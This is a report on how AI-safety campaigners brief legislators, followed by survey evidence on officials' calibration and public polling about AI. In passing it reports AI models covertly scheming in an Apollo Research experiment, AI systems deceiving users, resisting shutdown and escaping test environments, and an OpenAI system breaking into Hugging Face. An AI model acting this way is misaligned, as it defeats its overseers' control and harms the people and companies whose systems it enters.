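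## How a private briefing is run

Most of the public evidence about private briefings comes from the people who gave them, whereas hearings leave a transcript. Three campaigns have described their meetings in detail. Akash Wasil met congressional staffers in 2023 while working with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, and described the meetings in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a published dialogue with hath. The Center for AI Policy, a separate group, lobbied Congress for binding safety laws until it ran out of money in 2025. García Martínez briefed British parliamentarians for ControlAI.

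| Who briefed | When | Meetings | Usual listener | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil | May to June 2023 | 50 to 70 | Junior congressional staffers | Comments on ideas for regulation |
| Center for AI Policy | 2023 to 2025 | 406 | Congressional staffers | Compulsory audits of the most advanced AI |
| García Martínez | September 2024 to February 2026 | 140 introductory | British parliamentarians | A signature on a public statement |

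All three wanted stricter rules for AI, and all had reasons to believe their meetings went well. There are many more company lobbyists, but they seldom write so openly about their own meetings. About 26% of federal lobbyists worked on AI at least part of the time in 2025, up from 11% in 2020, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*.

### Getting the meeting

Wasil had done little policy work before. He consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance, and one prominent person told him not to go. His short email to the staffers who covered technology said where he worked and that he was answering a government request for comments on AI accountability. Many staffers replied, and he doubts that as many would have replied about another subject.

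García Martínez started by looking for parliamentarians interested in AI, but this was slow. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reports that writing to strangers worked better than expected, because a 45-minute briefing offered lawmakers information that few could get from their own staff. She kept writing to those who did not answer, and some thanked her for it. At the end of a meeting, she tried to ask which colleagues might also be interested.

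PauseAI's *US Lobby Guide* advises constituents who want a meeting in Congress to allow four to six weeks, and to telephone if they have no answer after two. Members' Washington offices handle policy, while their district offices mostly handle constituents' problems.

The people who accept such invitations have some time and curiosity, so their reactions may not be typical. Wasil found staffers far more open-minded about extinction risk than he had expected, but he met only those who had answered an email about AI.

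He mostly spoke to legislative assistants and legislative correspondents, who rank below an office's legislative director and chief of staff. Rank doesn't always match influence, because a member may trust an intern who knows the subject. Two of the meetings led to an introduction to a member of Congress.

A reader who had tried similar work in Washington in 2018 objected that Wasil's account never mentioned committees. The reader argued that the offices easiest to reach often have the least influence, and that their staff are good at making visitors feel heard. Wasil agreed that committees matter. A committee's chair largely decides which bills it discusses, and can often stop a bill from advancing. AI has no committee of its own, but he thought a briefer could usually narrow a bill's likely destinations to one to three committees in each chamber. The reader's objection is serious for someone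 trying to pass a bill, but less so for someone who wants Congress as a whole to be better informed, because members with little influence over a bill still vote on it.

In Britain, García Martínez mostly met the parliamentarians themselves. About 42% of the sample were MPs, 35% were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She also values meetings with staffers, because they ask more questions and are franker about what they do not understand. She tries out new arguments on them first.

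### The opening and the explanation

Wasil asked staffers whether they had questions about AI or wanted to hear about his work. Most wanted him to begin. He introduced himself and CAIS, said he worked on global security risks from advanced AI, outlined some ideas for regulation, then stopped to let the staffer respond. At the end of May 2023, CAIS published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Wasil had helped draft it, and he mentioned it in his later meetings.

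García Martínez opens with the same statement and shows the legislator the list of signatories, which includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If she simply said that AI could kill everyone, the legislator would ask how, and as an adviser from a small campaign group she has little authority on the question. The list makes people want to know why those building AI are worried about it.

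The signatures are good evidence that informed people take the danger seriously, but they don't show how likely it is, because someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign. The list also contains only people who agreed, so a legislator cannot tell how many experts would have refused. A briefer can fix most of this with one more sentence giving the range of estimates from a survey that includes sceptics.

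The explanation comes next, and García Martínez advises starting with more basic ideas than seems necessary. Words like "AGI" and "frontier" lose people. She suggests the phrase "AI is grown, not built", which legislators can repeat to others. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but a neural network learns from large amounts of data, and its developers cannot tell how it works just by inspecting it. This makes it easier to explain why an AI system might do something nobody intended. As evidence, she uses an Apollo Research experiment on scheming, in which AI models covertly pursued aims their developers would not have wanted.

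She also compares AI with other dangerous industries. Engineers have to show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load, and companies have to test a new drug in stages before they sell it, so she argues that AI developers should have to demonstrate safety too. Legislators understand this quickly, but the argument assumes that AI is comparable to bridges and drugs, which is most of what people dispute. Engineers can calculate the load on a bridge, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for a language model, so a rule that developers must prove safety could mean anything from a long series of tests to a ban.

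Some people in these meetings did not know basic facts about AI. The staffers Wasil met asked what a large language model is and how many companies build the most advanced AI. British parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when AI systems deceive their users or resist shutdown, no engineer programmed them to do so. García Martínez also quotes the head of the Center for AI Policy, who in February 2025 met a House member unaware that people cannot easily tell how a language model works.

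In December 2024, at least five congressional offices, some of them on the Judiciary Committee, were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws do not cover AI developers. William Saunders had raised much the same problem before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee three months earlier. Those offices may have had nobody at the hearing, but the episode suggests that testimony does not automatically reach other offices, and that a briefer can use a private meeting to pass on a fact already in the public record. Briefers can fill gaps like these without asking anyone to accept a disputed forecast.

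### Questions and objections

Wasil's listeners usually asked about extinction, other AI problems such as deepfakes, or how to regulate without stifling innovation or losing to China. Few had firm views on the danger. Some were already worried about something like Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. Many who seemed worried had no plans to work on the problem and were glad that someone else was. A long list of other priorities kept them from acting, and more evidence of danger might not have changed that.

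Other people doubted that AI could do much. One British staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" A parliamentarian thought a company's board would stop an AI project if it became too dangerous. García Martínez suggests asking such a person whether boards always prevent harm, and most will agree that they don't. This is a fair reply to someone who is certain the board would step in, but it only shows that boards can fail. A parliamentarian who thinks boards usually succeed has a better argument, and deserves an answer about how often and how badly boards fail.

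An AI system does not have to be conscious or evil to scheme, though she also warns that people may assume it does. The system only has to work out that another strategy would serve its own goal better than the one its developer intended.

### The request and the follow-up

Halfway through one explanation, a British parliamentarian stopped García Martínez to ask what they could do about it, adding, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez has since mentioned possible next steps earlier in briefings. One legislator cannot control the development of AI, but can put a question to a minister, speak in a debate or sign a statement.

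Many congressional staffers asked Wasil whether he had draft legislation. He had only a response of more than 20 pages to the government's request for comments, and he later wished he had brought a short draft bill and a one-page summary from the start. About 10% of the offices he met with were thinking of introducing AI legislation or taking a leading role in someone else's.

The Center for AI Policy met with more than 50 staffers while it was still drafting its model bill, according to *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*. The finished bill, from April 2024, would have required developers of the most advanced AI to pass an audit and allowed a government office to block a release. Staffers often asked what other groups thought of the bill, since few offices want to back one that cannot pass. Three times, an office accepted the Center's edits to a bill the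 office was drafting, but none of those bills became law.

Wasil wrote to everyone again when he finished his response, and sent a personal message after the best meetings. He thinks most of the value came from the few staffers who kept sending him questions, introduced colleagues or wanted to work with him. Only about four cared a lot about extinction risk and could also help with legislation.

The Center for AI Policy met with most of the staffers responsible for AI about once a quarter, for half an hour each time. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, estimated how much attention a proposal gets. A staffer who works 3,000 hours a year on six policy areas has 500 hours for each. If each area has 20 topics, AI gets 25 hours, and each of 25 competing AI proposals gets one. Interruptions reduce that hour to 20 or 30 minutes. The calculation assumes that staffers divide their time equally, and AI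 probably gets a larger share now. Even so, one meeting may account for much of the thought an office ever gives to a proposal, and the staffer may never look up what the briefer leaves out.

### Which danger to mention first

ControlAI leads its briefings with the risk of extinction. A third of the first 70 or so parliamentarians whom García Martínez briefed agreed to sign its campaign statement, which contains the word "extinction", and ControlAI reported 125 signatories by May 2026, as *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* notes. The staffers and MPs who first saw the statement had all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing that word. The signatures disprove that prediction, but they don't show that the word helped, because ControlAI does not describe trying a milder statement on similar people.

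García Martínez concluded from this that a briefer should ask how many people gave a piece of advice, and should need much more advice before changing a central message. This makes sense for advice about what will persuade people, but not for advice that the message is inaccurate, since one person spotting a factual error is enough to justify a change.

The best argument for leading with extinction is honesty, at least for a briefer who considers it the main danger. Soares argues in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* that milder arguments don't quite make sense coming from someone who thinks them secondary, so listeners suspect that the speaker is confused or hiding something. Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, has spoken to elected officials since mid-2023 and finds that they respond far better to direct talk about superintelligence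 than to an opening about deepfakes.

The approach has drawbacks. A listener who has never thought about the subject may take it for science fiction, and the meeting may end before the briefer gets to the evidence. A listener who is persuaded may be swayed by famous names. The briefer also spends most of a short meeting on the danger experts disagree about most, which leaves less time for biological weapons or computer attacks. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, another essay by Soares, advises against sounding ashamed of one's fears, because listeners notice, and says people are more likely to take a threat seriously if the speaker treats it as obvious. That is probably true, but it would also be true of a false claim. A legislator should therefore give little weight to how sure a briefer sounds, and García Martínez herself says confidence is easy to come by in Parliament.

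Wasil took a more cautious approach in 2023. He openly included loss of control and superintelligence in a longer list of threats, but rarely made them his main point. A list suits a briefer who is unsure which danger is greatest. It also lets a staffer who rejects one argument accept another, and it more closely reflects the range of worries among researchers.

However, a list can make a remote possibility and a present problem look equally likely, or leave the listener remembering only the familiar items. Wasil later said he would probably emphasise loss of control and superintelligence more if he did it again. He also now thinks it is more important to explain that AI might automate AI research and improve very suddenly, and he sees more interest in this in Washington than in 2023. He had no direct evidence that the list had failed, so his change of mind is one experienced person's judgement.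 That judgement looks better now that AI companies are openly trying to automate their research, because a briefer can point to work already under way.

A briefer can also begin with present harms, such as fraud and sexualised deepfakes. Legislators can check that these exist, and constituents already complain about them. For a briefer who thinks these harms are the most important problem, as surveys suggest many AI researchers do, this is the honest way to begin. Members of Congress often raise them anyway. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, reports that members at a House roundtable in April 2026 asked about sensitive government data in chatbots, pornographic images of real people, and AI that might refuse military orders on moral grounds. They then discussed whether AI could destroy humanity.

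To meet new people, the Center for AI Policy held expert panels on familiar subjects, such as AI and music or AI and education. These attracted staffers who would not have come to an event about catastrophe. But a staffer who came to hear about music may feel tricked when the conversation turns to catastrophe. If the conversation never gets there, the office may support a law against deepfakes and believe it has dealt with the danger the briefer had in mind. Such a law may be good, but it would do almost nothing about loss of control.

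Listeners' reactions also depend on what the briefer asks for. The Center for AI Policy found that staffers would listen when it spoke openly about catastrophic risk, but when it raised a ban or pause on superintelligence, they gave it blank stares and soon ended the meeting. In Britain, ControlAI first asked for binding regulation and later for a prohibition, which some MPs have called for. British legislators risked less by speaking in a debate than an American office would by sponsoring a bill, and most of ControlAI's progress came later. According to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), the group had also briefed more than 90 congressional offices by March 2026, so American evidence on the direct approach may soon improve.

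### "What is the harm?"

Two members of the House who knew more about computing than most of their colleagues were unconvinced by general warnings in 2024. One was Ted Lieu, a Democrat with a computer science degree, who had said in 2023 that the most advanced AI "freaked" him out. By 2024 he was co-chair of the House task force on AI, and he told Politico that fear was not enough to justify legislation and that he needed to know "what is the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop".

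Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair, had an advanced degree in AI. He told the same reporter that requiring licences for advanced AI was "the wrong path", and that AI's serious negative effects did not include "an army of evil robots". According to WTOP's *Road to Responsible AI* (2024), he believed most people got their idea of the danger from *Terminator*, while the task force was looking at problems such as disinformation and national security. In Fox News' *AI expert in Congress warns against rush to regulation*, he argued that Congress had to know exactly which dangers it wanted to avoid before it regulated.

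Lieu had asked which disaster a law would prevent, and one common answer is that waiting for proof is dangerous. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, said that if Congress waited for concrete harms from the most advanced AI, regulation would almost certainly come too late, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). He may be right, but Lieu had not asked for a disaster to happen first. A briefer could have answered him in 2024 by describing a case in which an AI system with internet access breaks into other companies' computers and its developer cannot stop it quickly. Stuart Russell had described something close to this a year earlier, when he proposed a kill switch to the Senate.

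In July 2026 Rep. Ted Lieu proposed a kill switch himself, with the Republican Nathaniel Moran. Their bill would require developers of the most powerful AI to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown to prevent catastrophic harm, and companies would have to report incidents and preserve the records. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Lieu's office, gives two recent events as reasons for the bill. OpenAI's system had broken into Hugging Face, and the Commerce Department had used an export law to force two Anthropic models offline because of what they could do in cyberattacks. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu describes that law as a blunt instrument not designed for AI emergencies.

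Obernolte's proposal came a month earlier, in June 2026, when he and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of a national AI law and invited comments before formally introducing it, according to his office's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft would require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, undergo a form of outside audit, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. The draft is much closer to what Helen Toner requested in 2024 than to a licensing requirement.

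Obernolte's draft does not show that he has changed his mind about evil robots. LawAI, a legal research group, reports that he had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to join him. He may have included the provisions on catastrophic risk to win her support.

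Lieu and Trahan both cite events rather than briefings, though earlier meetings may have helped them understand those events or find a remedy quickly. But a briefer would be wrong to present the Hugging Face attack as proof of extinction risk. It answers Lieu's question about computer attacks but is only weak evidence about whether AI could kill everyone, which would take many more steps. Connor Leahy of ControlAI distinguished the two when he endorsed Lieu's bill, calling it a great step but saying that extinction risk needed more work.

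### When the briefer wants a signature

A briefer who wants a legislator's signature has a reason to leave out doubt. Telling a legislator who is about to agree that "many specialists think this is very unlikely" can only put the signature at risk, and the briefer can leave it out without lying.

A briefer who says only true things can still shift a trusting legislator's estimate a lot by leaving evidence out. Suppose a legislator thinks some claim is 10% likely, and there are ten independent pieces of evidence about it. Five of them double the odds and five halve them. A legislator who hears all ten will end at 10%. One who hears only the five alarming pieces, and believes there are no others, will go from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 32 to 9, which is 78%. One who hears only the five reassuring pieces, and believes the same, will fall to about 0.3%.

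Practice can make the problem worse. García Martínez keeps about 80% of her pitch the same and experiments with the rest, watching for when a parliamentarian makes a note or loses interest. Most people learn to explain things well this way, but it tends to remove caveats, because they rarely hold attention. She also advises against dense detail, because legislators have to be able to repeat the argument to others.

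To her credit, García Martínez tells briefers not to lie, to say how certain they are, and to admit when a question is outside their expertise. She rejects changing the message to please a party. Yet she states as fact that nobody can develop superintelligence safely or controllably. Many experts would dispute that claim, and a legislator who heard it only from her would not know about the disagreement.

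*AI Safety Briefing*, a handout that a volunteer made for meetings with Congress in 2026, goes much further. It gives a single estimate of the danger, Dario Amodei's 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe, with no date or lower estimate. It reports that AI systems have escaped secured environments and deceived researchers in tests, without describing the tests, and concludes that "the time for Congress to act is now". The companion *Cheat Sheet* lists "key stats to drop" in conversation and calls ControlAI's 140 briefings "congressional", although they took place in Britain. The mistake is harmless, but it shows how facts can change when one campaign borrows from another.

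Lobbyists know that a briefer who asks for nothing can seem more trustworthy, even when they have an interest in the outcome. Varun Krovi, who lobbied for the CAIS Action Fund, said that offering to answer technical questions without requesting a vote builds trust and is "incredibly powerful", according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. The Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, described educating Congress as its main activity. Most industry lobbyists were trying to convince Washington that fears about AI were overblown. Congress had passed no law to regulate AI, so they were succeeding as long as it continued to do nothing. A company that prefers the existing situation can therefore present its lobbying as education, while a group that wants a new law has to ask for it, which makes its interest easier to see.

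Briefers should finish presenting the evidence before they make a request, and say when they are moving from one to the other. This is better than legislators asking all visitors to leave requests out, because many legislators want a request, and the parliamentarian who interrupted García Martínez had a good reason. Briefers should also mention any larger request that may follow. For example, a parliamentarian whom ControlAI asks to support binding regulation should hear that the group also wants a prohibition on superintelligence.

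Wasil distinguished between telling policymakers what you believe and telling them whatever they will receive well. He felt that the AI safety community in Washington discouraged the former, though he accepted that some people would lose influence by being completely direct. Directness helps a legislator learn what one briefer believes, but a sincere and frightened briefer can still be wrong, so the legislator also needs to know how many informed people disagree.

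### What a balanced briefing contains

- The event that the briefer is worried about, with a date.
- A range of expert estimates for that event, including those of people who think it very unlikely, with who gave them and when.
- The steps that lead from today's AI systems to the harm, and which of them experts dispute most.
- The conditions behind each piece of evidence, such as a made-up test, in the same sentence as the finding.
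- The best argument against the briefer's view, and the name of a person who would make it well.
- Something that could happen in the next few years and would make the briefer more worried, and something that would make them less so.
- Who pays the briefer, and what that organisation ultimately wants.
- The request, after the evidence, with its main cost and at least one alternative. One alternative is to wait, and the briefer should explain what waiting would risk.
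- A page for the staffer to keep, with sources for every figure. It has to include the doubts, because whoever writes the memo for the member may rely on nothing else.

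## What officials and the public say when asked for their estimates

Legislators seldom give numerical estimates of what they believe, so the best direct test of calibration in government comes from national security officials. Between 2015 and 2023, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman asked 1,894 of them to estimate the chances that various statements about world affairs were true, then scored their answers. Pollsters have since asked officials and the public about AI, but few of their surveys can show whether the answers are accurate.

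### How often confident officials are right

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed students at four defence colleges in North America and Europe. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and about three quarters were serving in the military. The colleges made the survey part of their courses, and participants received feedback on their biases. In most classes more than 90% took part, so the results depend little on who chose to answer.

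Each person judged 30 to 40 statements, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. The next table shows how often statements were true at two other levels of confidence, and compares the officials with volunteers in a large forecasting tournament and with paid online survey respondents.

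| Probability given | True for officials | True for tournament volunteers | True for paid respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| 95% | 62% | 85% | 55% |

The volunteers answered different questions, which may have been easier. But the paid respondents took the same survey as one class of officials and did about as badly, so a career in security seems to have done little to reduce overconfidence.

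Across all their answers, the officials had an average Brier score of 0.280, where lower is better. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and 68% of the officials did worse than that. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. For comparison, picking probabilities at random would score about 0.335, and a person who says 90% when 57% of the statements are true would average 0.33² + 0.57 × 0.43, or about 0.35.

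The officials did know something, because the statements they considered more likely were more often true, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every statement.

They also leaned towards false positives, or believing false statements. Statements they rated at 10% were true 32% of the time, a gap of 22 percentage points, compared with a gap of 33 points for statements they rated at 90%. Friedman's wording of the statements could have caused this, so he tested pairs of opposites. Half the participants estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more. The two average answers should add up to about 100%. Across 280 such questions, they added up to an average of 110%, and the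 total exceeded 100% for 244 of them.

Naming a possibility therefore seems to add about five points to its estimated probability. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how something could be true than how it could be false, or that they tend to agree with whatever someone puts to them. A briefer who asks only how likely AI is to escape human control may get an inflated answer for the same reason. Asking half the staff in a meeting how likely people are to keep control instead would help reveal any inflation.

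### Two minutes of training

Friedman also tested a way to reduce overconfidence. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen participants spent an average of two minutes reading a text which explained that earlier officials had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have done better with less certainty. The text included a graph of the earlier results. These participants had a better average Brier score (0.274) than the 643 who did not see the text (0.291).

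This is a good improvement for two minutes of training, but 0.274 is still worse than the score from answering 50% to every question. The training mostly made people more cautious. Their answers were on average 23 points away from 50%, compared with 28 points in the other group, and this difference accounts for about 91% of the improvement. The training did little to help them tell true statements from false ones. Participants took the survey straight after reading the text, so the experiment did not test whether the caution lasts.

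### Why this may not hold for AI

Friedman's participants gave quick answers with nothing at stake, and officials who write a considered assessment may behave differently. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found the analysts underconfident, and another of 199 American judgments on nuclear proliferation, in which early overconfidence was followed by better assessments. A legislator who has just sat through a hearing is probably more like Friedman's participants than like an official writing an assessment, but none of those participants took part as a legislator.

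The choice of statements also matters, because a quiz weighted towards surprising facts will make everyone who takes it look overconfident. Friedman found similar results for nearly every subset of his questions, which makes this explanation less likely, but none of his examples concerns AI. A lean towards false positives would make estimates of AI progress too high, but some well-known errors have been in the opposite direction. Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament, for example, underestimated AI progress.

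His practical advice can also mislead when applied to extinction risk. He tells officials to treat a likely outcome as closer to 60% than 90%, and an unlikely one as closer to 40% than 10%. This suits the statements he asked about, because even those that officials rated at 10% were true about a third of the time. But a legislator who thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction, and who follows the advice literally, would end up near 40%. An overconfident person should move towards the rate at which similar things happen, and nobody knows that rate for an unprecedented event.

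Using numbers made security professionals more overconfident in the 2017 experiments by Friedman and colleagues, but avoiding numbers does not solve the problem. Some participants in the later study answered in words, and the statements they called "almost certain" were true only 68% of the time.

### What security practitioners think about AI

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed practitioners about AI itself. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 111 of the 350 people invited completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July. Most answered online, but 16 were interviewed and may have felt some pressure to sound responsible.

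The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and they clustered towards both ends, so few respondents gave an answer near the median.

The wording may explain part of this spread, since two respondents who agree completely about the future could still answer 75% and 15% if they read the question differently. The report paraphrases its questions, its appendices omit the questionnaire, and its account of this result does not define "outside human control". Someone who takes the phrase to include a group of AI agents breaking out of a test for a few days should give a very high probability. OpenAI disclosed such a case, the attack on Hugging Face, six days after the survey closed. Someone who takes it to mean AI that people can never bring back under control could reasonably give a much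 lower probability.

Answers to other questions suggest that many respondents did not have a permanent disaster in mind. Although 87% put the chance of AI operating outside human control at 10% or more, only 26% put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 that high. A majority put the chance of extinction within fifty years below 1%. These answers are consistent if most losses of control would be temporary or limited, but a legislator who heard only the 33% figure would probably picture something worse.

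The survey also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 people gave concrete answers to both this question and the one about how high the risk is. Of those, 61% put the risk "at or above" the level they found acceptable, a result emphasised in the report.

| Estimated risk compared with the accepted level | Share of the 56 | People |
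|---|---|---|
| Higher range | 45% | About 25 |
| Same range | 16% | About 9 |
| Lower range | 39% | About 22 |

The respondents chose from ranges, so the nine people in the middle row could have thought the risk was above or below their limit. Without them, those who clearly considered the risk too high are a minority of the 56 and less than a quarter of all 111 respondents. Elsewhere the report states that most respondents put the risk above their own limit, which its figures contradict. Even in a random sample of 56 people, the 61% would have a margin of error of about 13 points.

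Tkeshelashvili, a co-author of the survey, exaggerated another result at the launch event, describing the respondents as "very confident that AI will operate outside of human control within ten years" (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). Half of them had put the chance at 33% or less, so a staffer who relied on the event would have got the finding roughly backwards.

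### Who those practitioners were

The 111 were a convenience sample. The Institute found people through its professional networks and asked them to suggest others. It acknowledges that this may have produced too many people who already consider AI an important issue. About 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some way. A larger sample from the same networks would have the same bias, although the Institute's chief executive and a retired general write in a foreword that the sample size was designed to avoid too much bias in either direction.

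Few respondents came from Congress. Of the 87% who had worked in the US government, 17%, or about 16 people, had been members of Congress, congressional staffers or employees of one of its support agencies. The results therefore describe the officials and experts who advise on security, and provide very little evidence about legislators.

The Future of Life Institute supported the survey and was a partner in the project. It also organised the open letter for a pause and published a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that supporters do not determine the conclusions, and two of the four authors work for the Forecasting Research Institute. The sponsor had an interest in which results received attention, although it could not change what respondents typed. Both the 61% and the "very confident"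 remark lean towards its position.

The median respondent expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains by 2032. The report says this is close to the predictions of professional forecasters, and cites the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, and the forecasting website Metaculus. It does not compare the result with the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which answered at about the same time. The median expert on that panel expected it to take until 2050 for people to agree that AGI exists, if they ever do. The definitions differ, but probably not by enough to explain the 18-year gap.

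One part of the survey incidentally tested the quality of people's reasoning. Respondents gave the dates by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching each milestone, and these dates have to come in that order. Seventeen of the 111 respondents gave dates that did not, and two more gave them exactly backwards, probably because they misread the labels. Some of the seventeen may also have misread the question or hurried. Even so, about one in seven of these experienced people failed a basic consistency check, which is a reason to explain probabilities slowly in a briefing.

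Respondents also criticized their colleagues. Many wrote that the security community underestimates the pace of AI, and one complained, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Others thought leaders overestimate what AI can do now and underestimate how hard it is to build into military equipment. Both could be true, but the survey did not check these opinions about other people's calibration.

### Legislators and their staff

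*The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (Punchbowl News, 2025) asked 85 senior congressional staffers whether Congress would pass a law in 2026 overriding state rules on AI. A quarter thought this likely and 70% thought it unlikely. Congress had not passed such a law by early December 2026, so the majority will probably be right.

The staffers answered in words, so scoring them requires some assumptions. If "very likely" means 90%, "somewhat likely" 70%, "somewhat unlikely" 30% and "very unlikely" 10%, those who gave an opinion will have an average Brier score of 0.19 if no law passes by the end of the year. This is better than guessing, but someone who gives every bill a 10% chance would do better still, scoring 0.01. Predicting that legislation won't pass is usually right and requires no knowledge of AI. An older edition of Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* also reports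 that only 13% of staffers expected Congress to pass AI regulation that year.

Republican staffers were far more likely than Democratic staffers to expect a law overriding the states (38% to 11%). They were also more likely to expect tariff relief for farmers (70% to 42%) and faster energy permits (71% to 32%). Their answer about overriding the states could be wishful thinking, since their party's leaders wanted such a law, but they may have expected more in general from a Congress that their party controlled.

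Other polls have asked congressional staff about their policy preferences. HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* reports that 57% of respondents favoured a combination of federal and state rules, with almost no difference between the parties. HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI* reports that 86% in another poll thought government rather than private industry should take the lead in regulating AI. "Nearly unanimous" overstates the agreement, since 23% of Republican aides chose private industry.

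YouGov surveyed 108 British MPs in May 2023 for Appraise, a network of people who work on AI policy. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44% felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. Only 6% believed that existing regulators had the skills to regulate AI (Carter, *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*). The sample reflected the House of Commons at the time, but about half the MPs elected in 2024 were new, so these figures are a poor guide to the present House.

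Surveys of American state legislators have drawn few replies. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 of them in December 2021 and heard from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. They found broad support for AI policy in both parties. The respondents resembled state legislators overall, except that slightly more were Republicans, but legislators who agree to answer questions about AI may be unusually interested in it. In a March 2026 poll of 40 Ohio legislators, most reported using AI in their work, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). This result shows their familiarity with the tools but doesn't show how well they judge the risks.

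The largest surveys of elected officials are now mainly of historical interest. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

| View of local officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
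| Republicans who agree | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who agree | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

The officials' views clearly moved after an important event, unlike those of the participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament. It is less clear whether the officials' views moved by the right amount. ChatGPT was good evidence that AI was progressing quickly, but much weaker evidence about whether AI's effects by 2100 would be good or bad. Hatz and colleagues also note that other influences during that year could have contributed to the change.

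About 52% of the local officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed. Neither this result nor the British figure of 23% is evidence that the respondents are well calibrated, though both look like healthy modesty. People can admit to knowing little about a subject and still assign a 90% probability to a specific claim about it. Nobody asked the officials or the MPs both to rate their knowledge and to estimate probabilities.

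### How wording moves public opinion

Legislators often learn what the public thinks from polls, and a poll's wording can change the answers enough to mislead them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a university survey of a random sample of American adults, conducted in June and July 2026. In that survey, 39% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, 18% expected a positive effect, and 35% expected positive and negative effects to balance. About 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

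Even this survey contains a question that is hard to interpret. When asked about AI's effect on "U.S. competition with China", 43% expected a negative effect and 5% a positive one. A negative answer could mean that the United States will fall behind or that the rivalry will become more dangerous, so a legislator could cite the result to support either faster development or restraint.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much the form of a question can affect the answers. Over two days in June, the Institute asked the same 1,007 likely voters about controls on advanced AI in three ways.

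| Form of the question | Share favouring control of AI |
|---|---|
| Agree or disagree with a statement | 82% to 86% |
| Choose between stronger and lighter oversight | 62% to 78% |
| Support or oppose a single proposal | 59% to 71% |

The questions also differed in content, so their format does not explain the whole gap. But the highest figures came from the format in which people's tendency to agree would raise the figures most. Friedman suggests that the same tendency may lie behind officials' false positives. One statement combined the claim that the risk of losing control of AI is serious with the claim that Congress should ensure someone addresses it. The 84% who agreed may have been thinking mainly of either one.

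The alternative offered matters even more. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters chose a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, but only 21% chose the ban over mandatory safety standards. A campaigner for the ban and an opponent could each truthfully cite the figure that suits them. In the same survey, support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the other option came with safety rules. A staffer who receives such a figure should ask what else people could have chosen.

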